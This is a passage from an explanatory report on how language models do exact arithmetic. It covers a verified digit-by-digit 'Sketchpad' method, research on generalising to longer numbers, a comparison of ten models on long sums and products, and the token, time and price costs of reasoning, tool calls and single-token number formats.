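Mohsenvand checked these theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Turkcan had earlier checked every case for one part of Loom by testing its subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

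### Margins against rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic inside the network, but graphics chips round numbers. The same model can also give slightly different scores on different devices. Mohsenvand therefore measures the margin of each view, which is how far the right output's score is ahead of the next best.

If rounding changes no score by more than τ, the right output still scores highest when its margin is more than 2τ. At worst, its score falls by τ and the next-highest score rises by τ. The smallest margin on the laptop that Mohsenvand used was 3.02, for adding 5 and 6 with no incoming carry. The model therefore still gives the right output if rounding changes each score by less than 1.51.

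The check must run on the device that will do the calculations, and it takes 3.5 minutes on the Apple M4 laptop. Processing several views at once also changes the rounding, so Mohsenvand tested every view in random groups of up to 32. No score moved by more than 1.09, which is within the limit, though the test covered only a sample of the possible groups. More drastic changes can break the model. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version to 4 bits per parameter, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9, so those outputs became wrong.

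By default, the software on a new device rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins. The guarantee formally requires rechecking all of them, and a user can ask for the full check.

### About a tenth of a second per step

On the laptop, each forward pass takes about 0.065 seconds plus 0.037 seconds per view. Taking the 56 steps of the running example one at a time would need about 5.7 seconds. The software can save time by working on independent parts of a calculation together.

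Mohsenvand tested 200 problems in a web browser, having fixed the test in advance. Every answer was exact:

| 50 problems each | Median time | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences, up to 20 digits | 2.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Division to 10 decimal places | 7.0 s | 13.3 s |
| Greatest common divisor | 7.0 s | 13.4 s |
| Square root to 6 decimal places | 9.8 s | 16.5 s |

Sketchpad also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with ten language models. The theorem matters more than either score because it covers untested problems.

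### Using the sheet in a conversation

Mohsenvand also trained a second version of the added parameters for a chatbot to recognise when it needs the sheet. When a reply needs exact arithmetic, the model writes a short block of calculations and stops. The runtime works through them on the sheet and adds the results to the text, and then the model continues.

This version started 98.9% of the calculations it should have, compared with 80.9% for the original model. On 780 new test items, 99.4% of its uses of the sheet were appropriate, compared with 97.1% for the original model with four examples in the prompt. The new version wrote the right calculation for 92.8% of word problems.

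The training also damaged other skills. On the 250 GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand used during development, the new version scored 1.6 points below the original model, within the 2-point limit set in advance. But it was the fifth candidate tested on those problems, so Mohsenvand tried it on 1,069 new ones. It solved 49.1% of them, 5.8 points below the original's 54.9%. On a separate test of general knowledge, it scored 2.0 points below the original.

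The new version solved fewer GSM8K problems than the original, probably because the training weakened its reasoning over several steps. The sheet does not seem to be the cause, since the new version did worse both with and without it. On the 619 problems where the new version used the sheet, it solved 327 and the original solved 368. On the other 450, it solved 198 and the original solved 219. The margins on the sheet itself remained large enough, and all 2,446 views still passed.

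### What the guarantee leaves to ordinary code

The guarantee covers the model's steps. Ordinary code, the runtime, lays out the operands, selects the three cells, copies digits and chooses the scaling factors for division. It also controls the outer loop of division and square roots, while in multiplication the model's outputs determine what happens next. The Lean proofs assume that the runtime shows the model only listed views and that the pencil-and-paper procedures are correct. Mohsenvand tested the first assumption on 1,000 random problems per procedure, and the runtime checks it again at every step.

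The guarantee also does not cover copying the problem onto the sheet, where a miscopied operand does the same harm as in a calculator request. In conversation, Sketchpad works much like a tool call, except that the network produces every digit of the result.

That difference doesn't make the answers more accurate for a user. A model that is right on all 2,446 views gives the same answers as a program that looks them up in a table, and Mohsenvand replaced the model with such tables when testing the algebra software built on Sketchpad. The table would be far faster than a network that takes a tenth of a second per step. The method would be more useful for a procedure whose steps are hard to program but few enough to list than for long multiplication, which is easy to program.

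## Do the methods hold up on numbers longer than those trained on?

Sketchpad works at any length because every step of a long calculation looks like a step of a short one. Most language models instead read both operands whole, so a longer problem looks unlike those they trained on, and their accuracy usually drops. Researchers have extended small networks to numbers about seven times as long as those in training, but most of their methods have to be in place before training begins. The strongest commercial models, which write long reasoning first, now add 100-digit numbers reliably but still make mistakes at 300 and 1,000 digits.

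### Positions, alignment and shortcuts

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, so it needs information about their order. One design gives each position its own learned list of numbers, called a position embedding, and adds it to the hidden state of the token at that position. Suppose a network is trained to add two numbers of up to 20 digits each, with one token per digit. The longest problem and its answer take 63 tokens. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes up to 303 tokens, but training never adjusted the embeddings for positions 64 to 303.

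Llama and most other modern models instead use rotary embeddings, which signal how far apart two tokens are. Ni (2026) explains in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that these also work poorly at distances that never came up in training. The two digits in a column are 21 tokens apart when adding two 20-digit numbers, but 101 tokens apart when adding two 100-digit numbers.

Attention also changes with length. An attention head divides a total weight of 100% among the tokens it can read, so each extra token slightly reduces the weight on the others. For example, a head might give the right digit 148 times as much weight as each other token. With 62 other tokens, the right digit gets 70% of the total, but with 302 others it gets only 33%. Wei blames this effect for the failure of the transformers that had learned single steps of multiplication perfectly on small grids.

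The network also has to match up digits of the same place value. Here is 74,829 + 6,153 = 80,982 with the units written first, as many of these experiments do:

| Text | 9 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | + | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | = | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
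| Place in the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To write the units digit of the answer, the network needs the 9 at position 1 and the 3 at position 7. If the first number had 20 digits, the 3 would be at position 22. The network can therefore use a fixed rule to find a column from the bottom row but not from the middle row.

Finally, a network can learn a shortcut that works only on short numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny one-layer networks on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so they cover every rule that longer addition needs. On average the networks got 92% of them right, but accuracy fell to 0.08% when Shintani put a zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056.

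Training on both formats raised accuracy on the longer format to 44%, but the networks still got almost no true three-digit sums right. When two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise, and the networks had learned to treat that digit as a carry signal. In 289 + 173 = 462, such a network would tend to write 1 where the 4 belongs. Extra examples aimed at this confusion removed the preference for the carry digit, while the same amount of familiar material did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums stayed below 5%, because the networks then often got the top two digits right and the lower two wrong.

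These networks are far smaller than any language model, and they got some sums wrong even in the format they were trained on. Their failures still show that learning every single-column rule is not enough to add longer numbers.

### Labelling digits by their place

Writing the units first lets the network work out each carry before it needs it, but this is not enough by itself. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that standard transformers still struggled with long addition, even with reversed digits and millions of examples.

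An earlier remedy, index hints, puts a letter before each digit to mark its place. With the digits reversed, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. The hints help, but they double the length of the answer. The results also depend heavily on the random seed used in training. Some networks were almost perfect at 100 digits, while others got nothing right at 90.

McLeish and colleagues instead gave each digit an extra learned embedding, called an Abacus embedding, for its place in its own number, as in the bottom row of the table above. During training, the count of places starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so a network that sees only 20-digit numbers still trains the embeddings for places up to about 120. In testing, the count starts from 1. An embedding that never came up in training would be useless, so the range of random starts also limits how long the test numbers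 can be.

Each network trained for a day on one graphics chip, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. On sums where at least one number was longer, up to 100 digits, a standard network with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% right. Feeding the original input into later layers again and running the same layers more than once raised this to 99.1%.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They replaced the ordinary position numbers with ones shared by digits of the same place value, padded the shorter operand with zeros and reversed the answer. One-layer networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 95% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits increased this length to 135, and training on up to 30 increased it to 200, the longest sums tested in that experiment. In another experiment,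 training on up to 160 digits increased it to 500. These figures are medians over several runs.

Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer network with shared positions can, in principle, add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its hidden states. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a solution. In their tests, networks with one to five layers did about equally well, but a six-layer network did slightly worse. The researchers suspect the larger network has enough capacity to learn a shortcut that fits only the training lengths.

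Place labels don't help much if the network trains on only one length. Shintani tried simplified versions of both methods on the tiny networks, and the networks got essentially none of the sums with an extra zero right. McLeish, Cho and their colleagues trained on a mixture of lengths, which may be one reason for the difference.

The gains on multiplication are much smaller. With Abacus embeddings, networks were almost perfect on products of up to 15 digits, but the training data included all those lengths. Cho and colleagues tested their method only on products with a two-digit second operand. A shared label lines up the columns of a sum, but each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits from different places.

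### Learning from its own answers

A network that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers too. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this to extend the range one digit at a time. They trained a network of 14 million parameters on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, written with their digits reversed. They then had it answer 50,000 new 17-digit sums, trained it further on a mixture of the old data and its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits and so on. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without being given any more correct answers.

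This worked because the answers at each new length were almost all correct. Ordinary addition, with the leading digit first, was harder. The network began to produce answers with missing digits, trained on them and got worse in the next round. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They fixed it by discarding any answer that was more than a set amount shorter than the longest in its batch. Starting from 10 digits, the network then kept its accuracy above 98% on numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

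For multiplication, the network learned to write out the steps, starting with products of up to five digits by five, and then trained on its own answers to longer problems. Without filtering those answers, it got only 13.7% of six-by-six products right after seven rounds. In a filtered version, five networks trained in parallel, and an answer was kept only if at least four of them agreed and it wasn't too short. On five-by-six products, the vote raised the share of correct training answers from 31% to 93.3%. With a faster schedule that added several lengths in some rounds, the networks reached perfect test accuracy on ten-by-ten products after 19 rounds.

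The researchers acknowledge that the fast schedule has a weakness, because they used the correct answers to decide which lengths the network was ready for. The method also counts as length generalisation only in a loose sense. By the end, the network has trained on 100-digit sums, although without being given the answers, and it usually extrapolates one digit at a time.

The table compares the main results. The last column gives accuracy on the longer numbers.

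| Study | Task | Longest numbers with supplied answers | Longest numbers reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLeish and colleagues, standard network | Reversed addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | 92.9% on average |
| McLeish and colleagues, modified network | Reversed addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | 99.1% on average |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition, reversed answer | 30 digits | 200 digits | Above 95% |
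| Lee and colleagues | Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly perfect |
| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Above 98% |
| Lee and colleagues | Multiplication with steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Perfect in the test |

### Reading one cell at a time

Much larger gains come from changing what the network reads at each step. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained very small networks to work on a grid, where at each step they read one cell, write one symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. The training data recorded what an expert program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. After training on 250 such records of decimal addition, with operands of up to three digits, the networks could add 5,000-digit numbers. After training on 10,000 records of decimal multiplication,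 with operands of up to five digits, they could multiply 1,000-digit numbers.

Papazov and colleagues required every step to be right on ten random problems at the reported length, and also on numbers made of one repeated digit. The second test matters because the Neural GPU, an earlier network that learned binary arithmetic, did well on random numbers but failed on long carries and repetitive inputs. They then extracted a table of exact rules from the trained networks and proved that it adds and multiplies correctly.

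Wei's grid network, which also works only on neighbouring cells, had a similar range. Its longest operands, of 4,096 bits, have about 1,233 decimal digits each. (Wei's figure of 2,467 digits is the length of the product.)

These two networks are not language models. They can't read a question, and someone has to lay out each problem on a grid for them. But they are evidence that a network can learn arithmetic that extends to very long numbers if each step depends on only a few symbols, as each step does in Sketchpad.

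### Why finished models rarely benefit

Most of these remedies are hard to add to a language model that has already been trained. Place labels work on single digits, but many models read up to three digits per token. Splitting numbers differently would give the model tokens it has rarely seen used that way. Its later layers have also learned to work with the old position signals.

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned already trained models with special position signals, different number formats or a different tokenizer. None of the configurations they tried did as well as the original design, but ordinary fine-tuning on numerical problems, with no changes to the model, improved results on many tasks. Ni reviewed a wider range of methods and reached the same conclusion, listing fine-tuning, written reasoning and tools among the options for existing models.

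Self-generated training is a partial exception because it doesn't change the network's design. Lee and colleagues applied it to two already trained Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the larger one progressed to longer numbers faster. But they replaced the tokenizer with one that reads single characters, and they tested only reversed addition. They didn't measure whether the models could still write ordinary text, which an assistant would need to do. McLeish and colleagues also left tests on natural language to later work, although they showed that Abacus embeddings can be combined with rotary ones.

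Finished models do get worse on longer numbers. Ni tested three families of commercial models on the problems from *Number Cookbook*, which also include comparing numbers and picking out digits:

| Model | Accuracy on shorter numbers | Accuracy on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

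Ni calls the two columns "in domain" and "out of domain", but outsiders don't know which lengths the companies used in training. The last two rows are the most useful because they come from the same model. More reasoning almost removed the drop on longer numbers, though it introduced some mistakes on shorter ones.

### Ten models on 220 problems

Mohsenvand ran the fullest comparison across lengths on October 31, 2026, testing written reasoning on much longer numbers. The test has 20 sums at each of five lengths, from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 products at each of six lengths, from 2 to 20 digits. Mohsenvand fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance. The prompt asked for the exact integer in a box, and a reply could use up to 32,768 tokens, including reasoning. A model that ran out of tokens or gave no answer scored zero on that problem.

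Three commercial models ran with reasoning set to high, and five open-weight models ran at their highest available setting. All eight got every 10-digit sum right, and every product of up to six digits. The table shows how many of the 20 problems each model got right at the other lengths:

| Model | Sums, 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits | Total of 220 |
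|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 152 |
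| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 149 |

Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as the commercial models on multiplication. The other four fell to 10–17 correct answers on 100-digit sums and got no 1,000-digit sums right.

The comparison also included two smaller Qwen models. Qwen3.5-27B got 121 problems right and missed two sums even at 10 digits. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Mohsenvand adapted for Sketchpad, got 23 right without written reasoning and only 3 with it, because it almost always ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

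Running out of tokens is a different kind of failure from finishing with a wrong answer. A user can see that a reply has stopped short, but a wrong 300-digit sum looks like a right one. Counting the two kinds separately gives a different picture of the models:

| Model | Right | Ran out of tokens | Wrong within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 | 0 | 4 |
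| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 199 | 17 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 168 | 48 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 156 | 18 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 152 | 63 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 149 | 68 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 | 93 | 6 |

Apart from Gemma, the models differ mainly in how often they ran out of tokens. The limit allows about 33 tokens for each column of a 1,000-digit sum and about 82 for each of the 400 single-digit products in a 20-digit multiplication. A model that writes a sentence about each column, or checks its work twice, will reach the limit. A higher limit might have raised the scores of several open-weight models, but it might also have turned some unfinished replies into wrong answers.

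Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, finished within the token limit on every 15- and 20-digit product but still got 26 of the 40 wrong. A higher limit would not have fixed those errors unless the model had also used the extra tokens.

When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got long sums wrong, their answers had between one and 637 wrong digits. A single slip, such as leaving out a digit while copying an operand, could produce hundreds of wrong digits because every later column would then add the wrong pair. Mohsenvand doesn't trace the causes.

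With 20 problems per length and one run of each model, small differences mean little. GPT-6.1 Sol did better at 1,000 digits than at 300, which is probably chance, and its lead of one problem over Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't establish which is better. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's 19 and Gemini 4 Argon's 9 on 1,000-digit sums is too large to be chance. A model that got all 120 products right could still have a true error rate as high as 2.5% on that mixture of lengths, at the 95% confidence level.

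The comparison doesn't show that these models are better at multiplying long numbers than at adding them, because the sums reach 1,000 digits and the products only 20. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers involves more columns than multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves single-digit multiplications, and the model also has to keep track of 2,000 digits of input.

### Where each method reaches its limit

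Direct answering fails first. In the Google addition study, Bie and colleagues found that most models made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits, and multiplication fails with far fewer digits. The position methods might extend the range for addition in a future model, but nothing comparable exists for multiplication. Self-generated training can't help either, because the model needs good answers to learn from, and Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on products without written steps do poorly even slightly beyond their training lengths.

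Written steps now work on much longer numbers, as the perfect scores on 20-digit products show. As numbers grow, though, the model can still make a mistake in its working or exceed the token limit. Longer tests can lower the estimated error rate, but by Mohsenvand's theorem about models that read their own earlier steps, no finite set of tests can rule out a failure at some greater length.

A tool call spares the model the long working, and a program that handles whole numbers of any size is as exact at 1,000 digits as at five. But the model still has to copy both operands into the request, which Dietz and Klakow overlook when they write that a model with a calculator can perfectly solve arithmetic of any complexity. Standard transformers struggle to copy strings longer than those they were trained on. Lee and colleagues' network, which started with strings of up to 10 digits, needed about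 100 rounds of training on data it generated itself to copy strings of more than 120 digits perfectly.

Large models copy far better than that network, but even rare errors add up over long numbers. If a model miscopied one digit in 10,000, it would copy two 1,000-digit operands correctly 82% of the time. If it also had to copy a 1,000-digit result into its reply, it would copy all three numbers correctly 74% of the time. Developers can avoid this by having software take the numbers directly from the user's text or a file, as OccamLLM's parser does.

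The Integrated Gated Calculator has a hard limit, ten digits in the published version, rather than a gradual decline in accuracy as numbers get longer. Dietz and Klakow note that 99% of the numbers in the MATH dataset have four digits or fewer. They compare the module to mental arithmetic, which people use for small numbers before turning to a calculator for large ones.

That is a reasonable defence for school and competition problems, but MATH is a poor guide to other uses. Yang and colleagues note that people who write such problems often choose simple numbers, to test reasoning rather than calculation. The numbers in company accounts and scientific data aren't chosen that way. A result can also be much longer than the numbers it is calculated from. The product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight digits, but the product of three can have twelve.

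Dietz and Klakow suggest that, for longer operands, the model treat the module's result as an approximation. They don't report a test of this, and the left-aligned layout complicates it. The eleven digits of 74,829,000,000 would leave no empty place to mark the number's size, so the module would process the number as 7,482,900,000, which is ten times too small. The model would have to detect the extra digit and correct for it, or detect beforehand that the number is too long and use a tool.

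## What does each method cost in tokens, time and training?

Long reasoning and tool calls let a model handle longer numbers, but both cost more than a direct answer. AI companies usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Hidden reasoning counts as output. Each output token takes its own forward pass, while the network can read a whole prompt in one pass or a few. Users also wait for the reply and sometimes pay for the computer that runs the tool, and developers may pay for training.

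### How the cost grows with the length of the numbers

Suppose a model multiplies two n-digit numbers and each token holds three digits. The product has up to 2n digits, so a direct answer takes about 2n/3 output tokens. In a tool call, the model writes both numbers in the request and the product in its reply, which takes about 4n/3 tokens, plus a fixed number to format the request. With either method, doubling the length of the numbers at most roughly doubles the token count.

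Written addition takes about one step per column, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. The number of steps grows much faster in long multiplication, which pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, which performs one small operation at a time, needs n × (2n + 4) steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, so doubling their length almost quadruples the number of steps.

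The number of tokens per step depends on the format. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of how repeated training examples affect a model, used worked solutions for products of two five-digit numbers in base 7. The solutions averaged 871 tokens, and the longest was 1,937. Sketchpad's method would take 70 steps for five-digit numbers, so the average is about 12 tokens per step. This is a rough guide, because some of the solutions used methods other than long multiplication.

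At 12 tokens per step, the output for a product of two numbers of equal length is:

| Digits in each operand | Direct answer | Tool call, without its fixed part | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 840 |
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 2,880 |
| 20 | 14 | 28 | 10,560 |
| 100 | 67 | 135 | 244,800 |

At this rate, the limit of 32,768 tokens in Mohsenvand's comparison would leave room for products of numbers with up to 35 digits.

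A built-in calculator uses as many output tokens as a direct answer. The Integrated Gated Calculator adds only about 0.2% to the computation in a forward pass because it is much smaller than the Llama model around it, but it only handles numbers up to a maximum length.

Each token of written working also takes slightly more computation than the one before it, because the attention heads compare it with all the earlier tokens. Software stores intermediate results for those earlier tokens so the network doesn't have to process them again, but writing T tokens still takes about T²/2 comparisons in each head. T grows roughly with n², where n is the length of the operands, so the comparisons grow roughly with n⁴, and doubling n multiplies them by about 16.

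For short calculations, the extra computation from attending to earlier tokens hardly matters. A forward pass in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 billion multiplications per token, one for each parameter. Attention adds about 260,000 for each earlier token (32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2), so it reaches 8 billion only when the text is about 30,000 tokens long.

### Pricing the running example

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. When a developer offers the model a tool, Anthropic also adds 286 tokens of instructions to the input. The other token counts below are assumptions:

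- The question takes 10 tokens and the answer 460422837 takes 3.
- Short working has one line for each of the four partial products and each of the three additions, which takes 71 tokens.
- Digit-by-digit working has 56 steps of 12 tokens each, or 672 tokens.
- The developer's description of the calculator takes 100 tokens, the model's request 40 and the returned result 10.

In a tool call, the model first reads 396 tokens, which contain the question, the instructions and the tool description. After the calculator runs, the model reads 446 tokens, the same 396 plus its own request and the result.

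| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10 | 3 | $0.10 |
| Short working | 10 | 74 | $1.52 |
| Digit-by-digit working | 10 | 675 | $13.54 |
| Tool call | 842 | 43 | $4.23 |
| Built-in calculator | 10 | 3 | $0.10 |

The number of forward passes that produce text equals the number of output tokens. The prices for the built-in calculator and the direct answer are hypothetical, because Opus 5.5 has no such calculator and users can't turn off its reasoning. A real direct answer may therefore cost more. Token counts also depend on how a model splits text. Anthropic estimates that the tokenizer in its models since Claude 4.7 produces about 30% more tokens for the same text than its older one.

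Short working costs less than a tool call here, but the model must multiply 74,829 by a single digit in one step. For a model that needs to write out every digit step, working would cost more than a tool call once the operands have three digits. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes 16 steps, which would cost about $3.90 per thousand questions, and multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 30 steps, or about $7.20.

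Most of the price of the tool call is for reading. This part can be much larger in a long conversation, because the model reads the whole conversation again after the tool has run. Rereading a conversation of 20,000 tokens would cost 8 cents at the normal price. Developers can have Anthropic store the text between readings, which lowers the price of rereading it on Opus 5.5 to $0.20 per million tokens, or 0.4 cents in this case. The price of a tool call therefore depends much more on the length of the conversation than on the length of the operands.

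A developer who runs the calculator on their own computer pays Anthropic only for the tokens. If Anthropic runs the code, each organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month, enough for 18,600 five-minute runs. After that it pays $0.05 an hour, with a minimum of five minutes. The minimum charge is about 0.42 cents, which would roughly double the price of the tool call in the table.

### Reasoning models write more than the calculation needs

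Measured token counts for reasoning models are far higher than those in the table. In August 2026 Ni ran Gemini 3 on the *Number Cookbook* problems with two settings for its hidden reasoning, which Google calls thinking. With minimal thinking, the model used 293 tokens per request, 124 for the input and 169 for the visible reply. With high thinking, it used 6,247, including 6,084 for hidden reasoning and 38 for the visible reply. Even with minimal thinking, the model was probably not just giving direct answers, since most of those need far fewer than 169 tokens.

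The extra tokens raised accuracy on longer numbers by 21.6 points, so each additional right answer took about 27,600 tokens. On numbers of ordinary length, the model used 21 times as many tokens and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Most of the gain on longer numbers came from tasks that require a procedure, such as addition, where accuracy rose by 28.7 points. It rose by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting their format. Ni also tested arithmetic problems from another benchmark, *NumericBench*, which uses shorter numbers. High thinking raised accuracy on those problems only from 77.0% to 77.2%.

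These results come from one author's run, and Ni reached the models through a proxy, a service that forwards requests to the companies. Some of the word-problem scores also look wrong. With minimal thinking, Gemini 3 got only 26.4% on a version of GSM8K with altered numbers, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B got 79.8% on the original GSM8K in the OccamLLM study. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on the altered problems (75.7%) than on a version made harder with an extra clause (85.5%). The scoring software probably missed the answer in some replies. If this also happened in the arithmetic tests, it could explain part of the drop on ordinary numbers. Scoring errors wouldn't affect the token counts.

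Kreitner and colleagues found that leading models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation, such as a multiplication or division with up to 15 significant digits. Sketchpad's method takes 510 steps for two 15-digit numbers, or about 6,100 tokens at 12 per step. The lower end of the range is therefore about enough to write out the calculation once, and the upper end almost five times. At Opus 5.5's output price, 5,000 tokens cost 10 cents and 30,000 cost 60 cents, compared with less than half a cent for the tool call in the running example. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use tools but couldn't check whether the commercial ones used them anyway.

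The base-7 products provide more direct evidence of wasted tokens. Every worked solution fitted within 2,048 tokens, but the model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* solved only 0.2% of 300 problems within that limit before training on them. With 8,192 tokens it solved 75.0% of products of the same length, so it could usually do the calculation but needed far more text than a worked solution. Some of the extra text may have gone into converting numbers to base 10 and back, because base 7 is unfamiliar.

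Trying a problem several times multiplies the number of tokens used. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave reasoning models 32 tries at each sum or product, with up to 10,240 tokens per try, so a single problem could use as many as 327,680.

### Storing a number in one token

Kreitner and colleagues propose to reduce these costs by giving every number a single token, however many digits it has. The question 74,829 × 6,153 would then take three tokens and the answer one. Their method, BitTokens, uses the same 64-bit format in which JavaScript stores ordinary numbers. One bit holds the sign, 11 bits hold a power of two and 52 bits hold a fraction:

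| Number | Sign | Power of two | Fraction (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74,829 | + | 16 | 1.14180 |
| 6,153 | + | 12 | 1.50220 |
| 460,422,837 | + | 28 | 1.71521 |

The first row means 1.14180 × 2¹⁶. To multiply two numbers, the network has to add the exponents (16 + 12 = 28) and multiply the fractions (1.14180 × 1.50220 = 1.71521). If the product of the fractions is 2 or more, the network halves it and adds 1 to the exponent.

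The network receives each bit as 1 or −1, added to the hidden state of a special number token. Kreitner and colleagues also include the bits of the number's reciprocal, such as 1/6,153, to make division easier to learn. When the network writes a number, an extra output layer predicts all the bits at once, and software sets each bit to 1 if its predicted probability is above 50%.

Training penalises each wrong bit equally, so a guess closer to the right answer can be penalised more than one further away. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), a guess of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while a guess of 3 (0011) gets only one wrong. Kreitner and colleagues found that the networks learned well anyway.

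Kreitner and colleagues compared BitTokens with two earlier ways of storing a number in one token, xVal and FoNE. xVal multiplies a single learned token by the number's value, and it did poorly on every task because of its limited precision. FoNE places the number on a set of circles, much like those that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. A network can add two such numbers by adding their angles, but Kreitner and colleagues show that multiplication has no similar shortcut, so the network has to recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into angles. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, while BitTokens was nearly perfect on all three.

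A drawback of using one token is that the network has to finish the whole calculation in one forward pass. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models to find the mean of a list, ordinary digit tokens did better, probably because the model could work on the answer over several passes. None of the methods did well on standard deviations or powers.

The 64-bit format also can't store every long whole number exactly, as the rounding error in Anand's test showed. Kreitner and colleagues tried BitTokens only on small models trained from scratch. They haven't yet worked out how software should find the numbers in ordinary text or how the model should choose the number of decimal places.

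### Are tool calls slow?

Dietz and Klakow argue that tool calls take longer because they need slow transfers of data between the graphics chip and the computer's main processor, which runs the tool. They give no measurements, and the explanation is implausible for a calculator. The operands and result of the running example fit in a few dozen bytes, and the links between the two chips carry billions of bytes a second. Even without a tool call, the software has to move every output token off the graphics chip to turn it into text.

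Several groups have timed the parts of a tool call:

- *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for running small models as agents, reports times for its calculator and for a Python program that starts afresh on every call.
- Abhyankar, He and colleagues (2024), in *InferCept*, timed calculator calls on word problems with large numbers.
- *AgentLens* (2026) measured Python calls in several agent frameworks.
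- *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and 30 calls to two public web services as stand-ins for tools.

*Exstill* (2026) puts the time a small model takes to write one token at about 2 milliseconds on a graphics chip that serves one conversation. The last column converts each delay into tokens at that speed.

| Step | Measured time | Tokens written in that time |
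|---|---|---|
| Calculator call in *EffGen* | 0.07 ms | 0.04 |
| Calculator call timed by Abhyankar and colleagues | 0.09 ms | 0.05 |
| Python program in *EffGen* | 28 ms | 14 |
| Python call in *AgentLens* | 41 ms | 20 |
| Web service in *Held While Waiting* | 0.97 s | 485 |
| Reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Held While Waiting* | 4.23 s | 2,115 |

The two calculator times cover the whole call, and both are far shorter than the time to write one token. At 2 milliseconds per token, the 43 output tokens of the tool call in the running example take 86 milliseconds. The direct answer takes 6 milliseconds, the digit-by-digit working takes 1.35 seconds, and a reply with 6,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 12 seconds. Sketchpad needs 5.7 seconds for the same product on a laptop. Each token takes longer with larger models and on chips that serve many users at once.

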